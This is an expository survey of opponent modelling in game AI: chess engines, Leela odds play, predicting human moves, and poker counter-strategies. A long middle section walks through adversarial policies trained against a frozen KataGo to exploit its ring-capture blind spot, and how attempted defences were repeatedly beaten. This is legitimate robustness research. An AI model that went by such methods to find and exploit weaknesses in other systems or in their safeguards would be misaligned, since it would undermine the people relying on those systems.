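The same situation arises in chess when a king and rook defend against a king and queen. In 1977, the chess machine Belle, using a database of this endgame, defended two such positions against the grandmaster Walter Browne. With perfect play, the side with the queen wins both within 35 moves, and the game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture. Browne failed to win the first game and won the second by capturing the rook on move 50.

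Donkers describes a rule that Peter Jansen proposed for such positions in the early 1990s. Among equally good moves, the program picks the one that leaves the opponent the smallest share of correct replies. If two of 20 replies are correct after one move and 15 of 20 after another, it plays the first. The share of correct replies is a crude measure of difficulty, because the only correct reply may be obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

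### Searching with a model of the opponent

Carmel and Markovitch in Israel developed a more general method, opponent-model search, in 1993. Iida, Uiterwijk and van den Herik developed it independently in the Netherlands the same year. The program has two evaluation functions, its own and an estimate of the opponent's. On the opponent's turn, it uses the estimated function to predict the reply, then scores the result with its own.

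In an example from Donkers, a program can move left or right. High scores are good for the program, so the opponent picks the reply with the lowest score according to the opponent's own function. Moving left leads to a score of 7. Moving right allows two replies:

| Reply after moving right | Program's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 |

Ordinary search assumes the opponent will answer a move right with reply B, which is worth 6 to the program, so it moves left for 7. Opponent-model search predicts reply A, which is worth 8, so it moves right. Compared with moving left, this risks one point to gain one, so the prediction needs to be right more than half the time. But the basic method treats its prediction as certain and would move right even if the opponent chose A only one time in ten.

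A program can also go wrong when it predicts the opponent's move correctly. Suppose it scores a position at 8 that is really worth 3, and the opponent scores it correctly. Ordinary search is usually unaffected by this error because it assumes the opponent will choose another reply that the program scores lower. Opponent-model search correctly predicts that the opponent will choose this position, but it mistakes the good move for a blunder and plays toward it.

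Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004), in *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, tested the method in an East African board game in which players capture and redistribute stones. They made five evaluation functions of different quality and played them against each other, with 2,000 games in each tournament. One side always used ordinary search to a depth of six half-moves. The other side tried several methods, and when it used an opponent model, it had an exact copy of the opponent's evaluation function. Adding up the results gives these totals:

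| Method of the side being tested | Games won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, same depth | 986 | 49% |
| Ordinary search, two half-moves deeper | 1,265 | 63% |
| Opponent model, same depth | 999 | 50% |
| Opponent model, with better prediction of replies | 1,057 | 53% |
| Opponent model, two half-moves deeper | 1,197 | 60% |
| Opponent model, with both improvements | 1,367 | 68% |

Differences of up to about 60 games could be due to chance, so the basic method gained nothing, even with perfect knowledge of the opponent's evaluation function. For the best of the five functions, wins fell from 287 to 256 out of 400. One reason is that the program predicted each reply with a search one half-move shallower than the opponent's. In the "better prediction" row, the two searches are equally deep.

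The model did help when the program also searched deeper and predicted well. The program then won 102 more games than with deeper search alone. But the games had no time limit, and the extra predictions take computing time that a program in a real game could use to search deeper. The researchers also tried using the model only to choose between moves that ordinary search scored equally, as in the traps that give nothing up. At the normal depth, the program won 1,074 games this way, 88 more than with ordinary search.

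### Contempt

Some engines have a simpler setting, called contempt, that changes the value of a draw. An engine normally scores a draw as 0, so it will repeat moves to draw if its best alternative scores slightly below 0. With a contempt of 0.3 pawns, it scores a draw as −0.3 and plays on from a position it scores at −0.2. Against a stronger opponent, the setting can be reversed so the engine accepts a draw when it is slightly ahead.

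It makes sense for an engine to avoid draws against weaker opponents because, under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above the opponent expects 0.76 points from a game, and a draw gives only 0.5. Contempt requires only a rough estimate of the opponent's strength, but it doesn't predict which mistakes the opponent will make. According to Donkers, programmers also adjusted other settings by hand for particular opponents. *Opponent-modeling in computer chess* (Pagé, 2005) suggested automating this by having an engine play a rival for weeks to find the evaluation weights that worked best against that rival.

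### Winning after giving up a piece

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without a piece. An engine that starts without a rook should lose to perfect play, so it has to play for mistakes from the first move. The most successful programs at odds games are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how Leela's developers trained special networks for these games.

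Leela's search also had to change. Leela examines a position by visiting possible replies many times. Its early visits go mostly to the replies its network rates as likely, and later visits shift toward those that turn out best. This is a problem in odds games because the longer Leela searches, the closer the opponent's predicted replies get to perfect play.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by stopping the shift for the opponent's moves after a fixed number of visits. Suppose the limit is ten, and the search has made six visits to a natural reply, three to another and one to a third. From then on, it keeps visiting the replies in those proportions, even if further search shows that the natural reply loses. It still searches for its own best moves as usual, so it improves its own play while continuing to model a fallible opponent.

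Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent. The first column shows how many positions the engine examined for each move:

| Positions examined | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With more computation, ordinary search eventually got worse at odds chess because it began to play like a normal engine that is a queen down, while search-contempt kept improving. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online, enough to raise a 50% score to 70%.

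Leela can now start a fast game without a rook and still beat some of the world's best players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 59 of these blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. At the Jerusalem tournament, it played strong club players and masters with an average rating of 2166, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games there, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once.

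Leela won in Jerusalem by keeping positions complicated until its opponents had made several errors, and rarely because of one obvious blunder. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97% on the chess site Lichess, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Opponents do much better with more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would score 50% at rook odds in a long game. The grandmasters in the blitz games had an average rating of 2714 but scored about 25%.

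In early 2026, grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela. Leela started each game without its queen, and the opponent started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14. The next best score with the same time limit was 25–32. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he said that having played many very fast games against the queen-odds version helped him. Playing for expected mistakes can therefore become less effective as the opponent gains experience.

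### Predicting which move a person will play

Leela's odds networks aren't fitted to a particular opponent. A program needs a model of human moves to estimate how likely a given kind of player is to make a given mistake.

Limiting a strong engine's search depth makes it play worse, but it doesn't make the engine err the way people do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) compared people's moves with those of Stockfish at different search depths. The strongest version generally predicted people's moves best, even when the players were fairly weak.

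The researchers instead trained Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each on games by people within a 100-point rating range. Each network outputs the move a player in its range is likely to make, without searching ahead. The researchers trained another network to predict whether a player was about to make a serious mistake, which is closer to what an engine needs for choosing when to set a trap.

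Later models have become more accurate. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested several on the same 884,049 positions from online blitz games:

| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024), with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game because people can memorize them, so these figures reveal little about how well openings can be predicted. It also leaves out positions after either player has dropped below 30 seconds on the clock.

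The best current models predict players' moves about equally well. In October 2026, the developer of Chessbook-1 compared it with Maia-3 and the new Allie 2.0 on 28,000 recent blitz positions. Chessbook-1 and Maia-3 were each right 57.3% of the time and Allie 2.0 57.5%, a statistical tie (Marcus, 2026, *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*). Weak players make more mistakes, but it is harder to predict which ones. All three models were right less than half the time for players rated 600 to 1000 and more than 60% of the time for players above 2200.

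Including the player's remaining time improves the predictions. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that uses the clock and is 1.3 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 overall, and 4.9 points more accurate in severe time trouble. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the clock times. Kumar S (2026) found in *Otter* that adding the last 20 moves to a model's input raised its accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4. A trap might therefore be worth setting when the opponent has ten seconds left but not when they have five minutes.

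### Models of one person

Data on the individual player has helped less. Maia4All gained about two percentage points in accuracy from 20 of a person's games, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports a gain of only 2.5 points for players with thousands of recorded games.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that describing a player's style helped even less among very strong players. Matilda starts with Maia-3's predictions, adds a chess engine's evaluations of the 16 likeliest moves, and can also use a description of the player's style, stored as 32 numbers. In blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, the engine evaluations raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, and the style description added only another 0.2 percentage points.

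The engine evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely would have lost to a tactic and the player avoided it. A model that does no calculation is therefore risky to use for setting traps, because it may predict that a strong player will fall for one that the player can see.

Even if the average gain is only 0.2 or two points, the difference could be large in a few positions. If a player makes a particular mistake 60% of the time and similar players make it 20% of the time, knowing the player's own rate would change the decision in the first example from the safe move to the trap. But the model would have to find that habit in the player's games and distinguish it from chance.

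### Does better prediction win more games?

A model that predicts an opponent's moves well may not help an engine choose its own. Donkers tested a version of opponent-model search in Bao that weighted several possible opponents by probability. The probabilities that best predicted the opponent's moves did not win the most games. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) found that the benefit of an accurate opponent model in a simple real-time strategy game also depended on the search method that used it.

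Large trials against people have mostly not tested whether predicting their mistakes helps an engine beat them. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports 7,483 blitz games on Lichess, in which 2,412 people played Maia or one of four versions of the original Allie. One version of Allie adapted to the opponent's strength, so it wasn't trying to win as often as possible. Another played at a fixed high level to show how strong the model could be.

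Joshi's 150-point gain is the closest result, because it came from changing how the engine predicts its opponent's replies. But search-contempt assumes the same kind of fallible opponent in every game. Maia4All and Matilda improved prediction, but their results don't show how many more points an engine would score against the person it modeled.

A direct test would have to use odds games, because a modern engine with all its pieces wins almost every game against a person. The same engine could play each person with ordinary search, with a model of typical players at that rating, and with a model fitted to that person. If the personal model raised the engine's score from 50% to 55%, detecting the difference would again take about 1,560 games with each method. Few people would play that many, so researchers would have to pool results across players. They would also need to mix the three methods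 throughout the trial, because people may improve with practice, as Xiong did.

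## Can a very strong program be beaten by a weaker one trained against it?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy (a player meant only to beat one fixed program) against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversarial policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human, but the policy itself loses to beginners.

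In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Training against a frozen copy

Like Leela Chess Zero, KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players without any search, and that with 4,096 visits it plays much better than the best humans.

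KataGo learned by self-play. The new player, called the adversary, learned in nearly the same way, but it played all its games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network as its opponent model. At each of KataGo's turns in the search, it picked a reply at random according to the network's move probabilities.

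The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but their attack did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access.

The model's one flaw was that it predicted KataGo's moves without searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search every time the adversary's search reaches KataGo's turn. If the adversary examines 600 positions and KataGo uses 4,096 visits, that could take more than two million extra visits for a single move. Simulating a shorter search may be enough, though. In five positions where the adversary had made a mistake that lost a won game, simulating ten visits of KataGo's search corrected the mistake in two, and 100 visits corrected it in one more. The other two needed 10,000 and 100,000 visits.

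The adversary's network started out random, so it would have lost every game against a strong KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore began with an early version of KataGo that played without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they matched it against a harder opponent, first later versions and then versions with more search, up to 131,072 visits.

### The first attack: passing too early

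The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search.

The adversary won by securing one corner and leaving stray stones in the area that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed, apparently far ahead, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had the adversary's stones in it. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 134 points on average, even though one more pass would make it lose by 86.

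Some people dismissed these wins as a technicality because human players would agree to remove the stray stones before counting. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games and was set to play by them. The trick was also easy to stop. With eight visits of search, KataGo lost only 15% of the games. The researchers also kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

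### The second attack: capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated to be about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in every match:

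| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

KataGo lost 36 of 50 games even when it used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. That result is consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

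The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring. It first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

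More search helps because KataGo can look ahead to the capture instead of relying on its network's evaluation of the ring. The researchers took ten positions where KataGo had made its decisive mistake with 1,600 visits and let it search longer. It found a correct move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

The adversary adapted when it trained against KataGo with more search. The point of no return then came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it failed to find a correct move even with a billion visits.

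### A player that beginners can beat

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat this adversary by 36.5 points with one color and 65.5 with the other. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about novice level. The adversary's search still modeled its opponents as KataGo, which gave the humans an advantage, but Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model of them would have helped it much.

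A beginner beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the beginner. A rating based only on the games at 4,096 visits would put the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo.

The adversary did poorly against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even those few wins are remarkable for a player of its level, since the best human players almost never beat either program.

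A person could transfer the idea to other programs much better. A researcher on the team who is an expert Go player studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on a Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would hardly ever lose with. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

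So the programs share a weakness, but the adversary learned to exploit it in a way that depended on how KataGo replies. A person who understands the goal can adjust when another program replies differently.

### Training the weakness away

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a player was already building the trap. They later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the updated networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of its games against the same version using 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

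Tseng and colleagues tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Won by the attack | Attack's training, as a share of the program's |
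|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
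| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo could normally capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. A person would avoid this by not offering the stones.

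During the nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. After each round, KataGo could beat that adversary and all earlier ones, but the next adversary usually learned another way to win. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 rating points.

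Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to test an explanation that KataGo's developer had proposed. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail for a ring that stretches across the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers estimated that theirs reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, but it lost 78% of its games to a new adversary with twice that much search. The 467% in the table overstates the extra computing this attack needed, because it includes the training of the original adversary, which the researchers used as a starting point. Continuing from there took less computing than training the transformer had.

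The defenses made KataGo harder to attack. At 4,096 visits, the undefended version lost 97% of its games, while one of the new attacks on the nine-round version won only 4%. But the adversaries kept winning with rings of a different size or with different stones inside. A person would hardly notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against all the variants in the same way. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning that a ring can be captured like any other group.

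### What has happened since

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reported better results from mixing both types of network. They played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo still lost to new adversaries after its developers had made it safe from the original one.

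KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and its self-play began switching to them in late August, according to KataGo's training site, which describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that a transformer alone won't remove the weakness. But their transformer had less than 2% of the training that KataGo's May 2024 network had, so the new networks may do better. Training a new adversary against them would test this. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

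### What a failed attack proves

An adversary's failure to beat a program is weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, but the second won all 1,048 of its games against the same program playing without search.

A successful attack puts a lower bound on a program's exploitability, because a best response would score at least as well as any attacker anyone has tried. Two perfect Go players who each took Black half the time would each win half their games, so the bound is the attacker's win rate minus 50 percentage points. The adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability there is at least 47 percentage points, and its 72% win rate at ten million visits suggests at least 22.

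By the same measure, the 42% win rate against the nine-round version does not prove that version is exploitable, because it is below half. It is still a bad sign for that program, since the attacker relied on a crude strategy that amateurs can stop. A player who used the trap and played the rest of the game well would presumably win more often.

Poker researchers had faced the same problem. In small versions of poker, a computer can calculate the exact best response to a program, but full two-player no-limit hold'em is too large. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling proposed an approximation called local best response. It uses the program's own strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given its bets so far. At each turn, it then compares folding, calling and a few bet sizes, assuming nobody will bet again afterward.

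Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and the attacker has a poor hand that would win 20% of the time if both players showed their cards now. Checking is then worth 2 chips on average. If the attacker bets 10, the program's strategy says that it will fold 60% of the time, which wins the attacker the 10 chips in the pot. The other 40% of the time the program calls with its better hands, and the attacker wins only one time in 20. When that happens, the attacker gains 20 chips, and otherwise it loses 10. The average after a call is

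0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 10 = −8.5,

so the bet is worth

0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × (−8.5) = 2.6.

The attacker therefore bluffs, because this program folds too often. (The figures are invented.)

The method is called local because it doesn't plan later bets, so a true best response may win much more. Lisý and Bowling used it on leading no-limit programs of the time and found that the programs were far from equilibrium play. These programs had done well against one another, but that is again weak evidence of how they would do against a player designed to exploit them.

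Wang and colleagues note that this method depends on rules of thumb from poker and can't be used for Go, where an attacker has to learn what works. They also describe a study by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an approximate best response to a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method is the basis for KataGo's. The attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

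Training attackers takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defense, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs less computing because it trains no attacker and searches directly for situations that a program handles badly. A method like this could supply more varied examples to train on, but like a trained attacker, it can't show that no weaknesses are left.

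### Why self-play leaves such gaps

A program that learns by self-play trains only against versions of itself. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither will try to capture it. Neither side then loses games because of the mistake, so training doesn't correct it.

How often a position appears in training also matters. KataGo has played about 106 million training games. If a dangerous ring appeared in one self-play game in a million (an invented figure), those games would include only about 106 examples. Starting 0.08% of games from such positions gives 800 examples per million games.

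In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Self-play concentrates on positions that strong players reach against each other, and the adversary wins by leading the game to other positions.

Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was the most likely cause after finding that a transformer had the same weakness. But Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network without self-play, on a million games between strong human players, and it still lost 70% of its games from the ring positions. The cause may therefore be that the training games contain too few dangerous rings, whoever plays them. The type of network also seems to matter somewhat, since the mixed network learned from the same human games and lost much less often.

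### Using exploiters to train a stronger player

If ordinary self-play doesn't produce the opponents that reveal a weakness, a developer can add them deliberately. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes how AlphaStar trained in a league of players with different roles. The main agents train to be strong against everyone. Main exploiters train to beat the main agents, and league exploiters train to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

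Suppose the main agent relies on building a second base early. An exploiter that plays only against the main agent may discover that a small early attack beats it. This works even though the exploiter would lose to most other players. The main agent has to play a copy of the exploiter until it learns to defend, and because the copy stays in the league, the main agent can't safely forget the defense later.

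ROA-Star, a later program for StarCraft II, extended this approach. Its developers gave exploiters specific strategies to try, so that they would search more widely, and trained the league's players to infer during a game what their opponent was doing and respond to it.

Poker programs have used leagues for a different purpose. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that trains against a league of strong players, its own earlier versions, and deliberately flawed players, such as ones that bet too aggressively or too cautiously. The agent learns to recognize and exploit common mistakes by playing the flawed players, while the league is meant to keep its general play sound.

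In that league, a new version of the agent replaces the lowest-rated member if its Elo rating is higher. This is a sensible way to collect strong opponents, but it could exclude a specialist. In a Go league with the same rule, an adversary that beat only KataGo might be rated too low to get in, although it would be the most useful opponent for KataGo to practice against. AlphaStar's design avoids this by giving exploiters their own place in the league. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest that training with a population of players might protect Go programs better than self-play, but neither group tested this.

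### Does the result fit the "spinning top" account?

In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that many real games have the shape of a spinning top. Ways of playing the game are arranged by skill, with the best at the top, and the width at each height represents how much non-transitivity there is among players at that level. The shape is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends. Players of middling skill can have very different styles and weaknesses, so cycles like those among StarCraft bots are common. Close to perfect play, few mistakes are left to exploit, and the better player should beat everyone below.

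On this account, KataGo should be hard to catch in a cycle, and Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against that expectation. One reply is that KataGo is better than every human but still not close to perfect, since it loses positions that an amateur would play correctly. If much stronger play is possible, cycles at KataGo's level are consistent with the account.

This reply doesn't fully explain the result, because the account mainly covers variety among players of similar skill. The Go cycle includes a program that can beat any professional and an adversary that plays like a novice. If skill means how well a player does against opponents in general, these two belong at opposite ends of the shape.

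The difficulty may come from the choice of players studied. Researchers can't examine every way of playing Go, so they study a sample, typically of players that learned to play well in general. Such a sample would not include a player whose only skill is beating KataGo. An account based on the sample may therefore describe those players correctly, but a program near the top of their ranking could still lose to an opponent trained only against it.

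## What does a player risk by exploiting an opponent?

The Go adversary beats KataGo but loses to beginners. Most exploiters have a milder form of this weakness. To score more than an equilibrium strategy would, a player has to leave equilibrium, and in a two-player zero-sum game every strategy outside equilibrium loses on average to some opponent. But the player can control how much to risk for a given gain.

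### Twice the gain for the same risk

Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time, always playing paper earns an average of 1/4 a game but could lose 1 a game if the opponent switches to scissors. A cautious player might instead play paper in a randomly chosen third of the games and pick each move with equal probability in the rest. This reduces the average gain to 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 a game. It also reduces the worst average loss, which comes against an opponent who always plays scissors, to 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 a game.

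The player can do better by choosing rock 1/3 of the time, paper 2/3 of the time and scissors never. Rock earns nothing against this opponent and paper earns 1/4, so the gain is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. The worst case is no worse than before:

| If the opponent always plays | Diluted paper | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Paper | 0 | −1/3 |
| Scissors | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Diluted paper risks 1/3 against scissors but nothing against paper. The other strategy risks 1/3 against both, which lets the player drop scissors, the losing choice against someone who favors rock.

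No strategy with a worst-case loss of 1/3 can gain more than 1/6 against the rock-lover. Let r, p and s be the chances of playing rock, paper and scissors. That gain is (p − s)/4. The loss to an opponent who always plays paper is r − s, and the loss to one who always plays scissors is p − r. If neither loss is above 1/3, their sum, p − s, is at most 2/3, so the gain is at most 1/6.

Moving from this strategy to always playing paper triples the possible loss, from 1/3 to 1, but raises the gain by only half, from 1/6 to 1/4.

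### Restricted Nash response

In poker nobody can find such a strategy by inspection. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to compute one by solving a slightly altered game. At the start of each hand, a hidden coin toss forces the opponent to follow the opponent model with probability p, and otherwise the opponent may play freely. An equilibrium strategy for the player in this game is called a restricted Nash response.

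When the opponent is free, it will choose whatever hurts the player most. The player is therefore looking for the strategy with the highest value of

p × (score against the model) + (1 − p) × (score against the worst opponent).

The parameter p expresses how far the player trusts the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a rival program that has just come out in a new version. If the player expects the new version to handle 75% of hands exactly as the old one did, p is 0.75. In rock-paper-scissors, the formula gives these values:

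| Strategy | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | −0.08 | **+0.04** | +0.14 |
| Always paper | −0.38 | −0.06 | **+0.19** |

Equal mixing is best up to p = 2/3, the compromise is best between 2/3 and 8/9, and always playing paper is best above 8/9.

No strategy scores more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also having a greater worst-case loss. If one did, it would have a higher value in the formula, and the restricted Nash response would not be the solution. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response.

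Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game was too large to solve, so they grouped similar hands together and solved the smaller game. They watched each of seven programs play, typically for five million hands, and built a model from how often the program took each action. They then computed a best response to each model, and a restricted response that could lose only about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the smaller game. All wins and losses here are in that unit. A player who always folds loses 750.

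| Target | Equilibrium against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response against all eight | Restricted response against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
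| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The last two columns are averages over the seven programs and the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56. The best responses won a lot from their targets but usually lost to the other programs. The restricted responses kept much of the gain against the stronger programs and only about a quarter of it against A60 and A80, but none of them lost on average.

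Whether a player should exploit an opponent depends on how sure the player is of the opponent's identity and how weak that opponent is. Against the opponents other than A60, the equilibrium program won 51 on average, the restricted response to A60 won 7, and the best response to A60 lost 472. If the opponent is either A60 or one of the others picked at random, the restricted response beats equilibrium play when the chance of facing A60 is above about 8%, and the best response becomes the best choice above about 23%. These thresholds are low because A60 was a failed experiment with enormous weaknesses. Against an opponent like S2298, where even the best response wins only 16 more than equilibrium play, a player would need to be much surer of the opponent's identity.

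The researchers also let a program use UCB1 to choose among four of these responses during 1,000-hand matches. Against the four programs that the responses targeted, the set of best responses won more on average than the near-equilibrium program did, but only because of its huge wins over A80. It did poorly against two programs that nobody had modeled, while the set of restricted responses won more from both than the near-equilibrium program did. Limiting risk seems to have favored responses that exploit common weaknesses over those that exploit one program's peculiarities. MChess's opening book, by contrast, lost most of its advantage when its rivals changed.

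### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

Using a single value of p means treating every part of the model as equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that this can make a restricted response worse than equilibrium play. Their opponent was a slightly too aggressive poker program, and a perfect response to it in the simplified game could win only 0.028 bets per hand.

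With a million observed hands, raising p improved the results against the model but made them markedly worse against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses riskier and less profitable. Even a million hands that the program had played against itself were no use. Games against Probe, a program that never folds and calls or raises at random, provided useful observations because they reached many more situations.

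The trouble came from gaps in the model. Where the researchers had never seen the opponent act, they assumed that it would always call. A response computed from this model exploits that assumed habit, for example by never bluffing in those situations. Rarely seen situations cause similar errors. If the opponent has acted only once in some position and happened to raise, the model predicts a raise there every time.

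Data-biased response fixes this by replacing p with a separate level of trust for each situation, based on the number of observations, n. Johanson and Bowling tried several rules, including

trust = P × n/10, up to a maximum of P, and

trust = P × n/(n + 1),

where P is an overall limit set by the player. If P is 0.9, three observations give a trust of 0.27 under the first rule and about 0.68 under the second. With no observations, the trust is zero. The opponent in the altered game is then completely free, so the player prepares for the worst, as in equilibrium play. The second rule also has a theoretical justification. It gives the best guaranteed result for a player who is unsure what to believe before seeing any data, as long as those initial beliefs carry no more weight than one observation.

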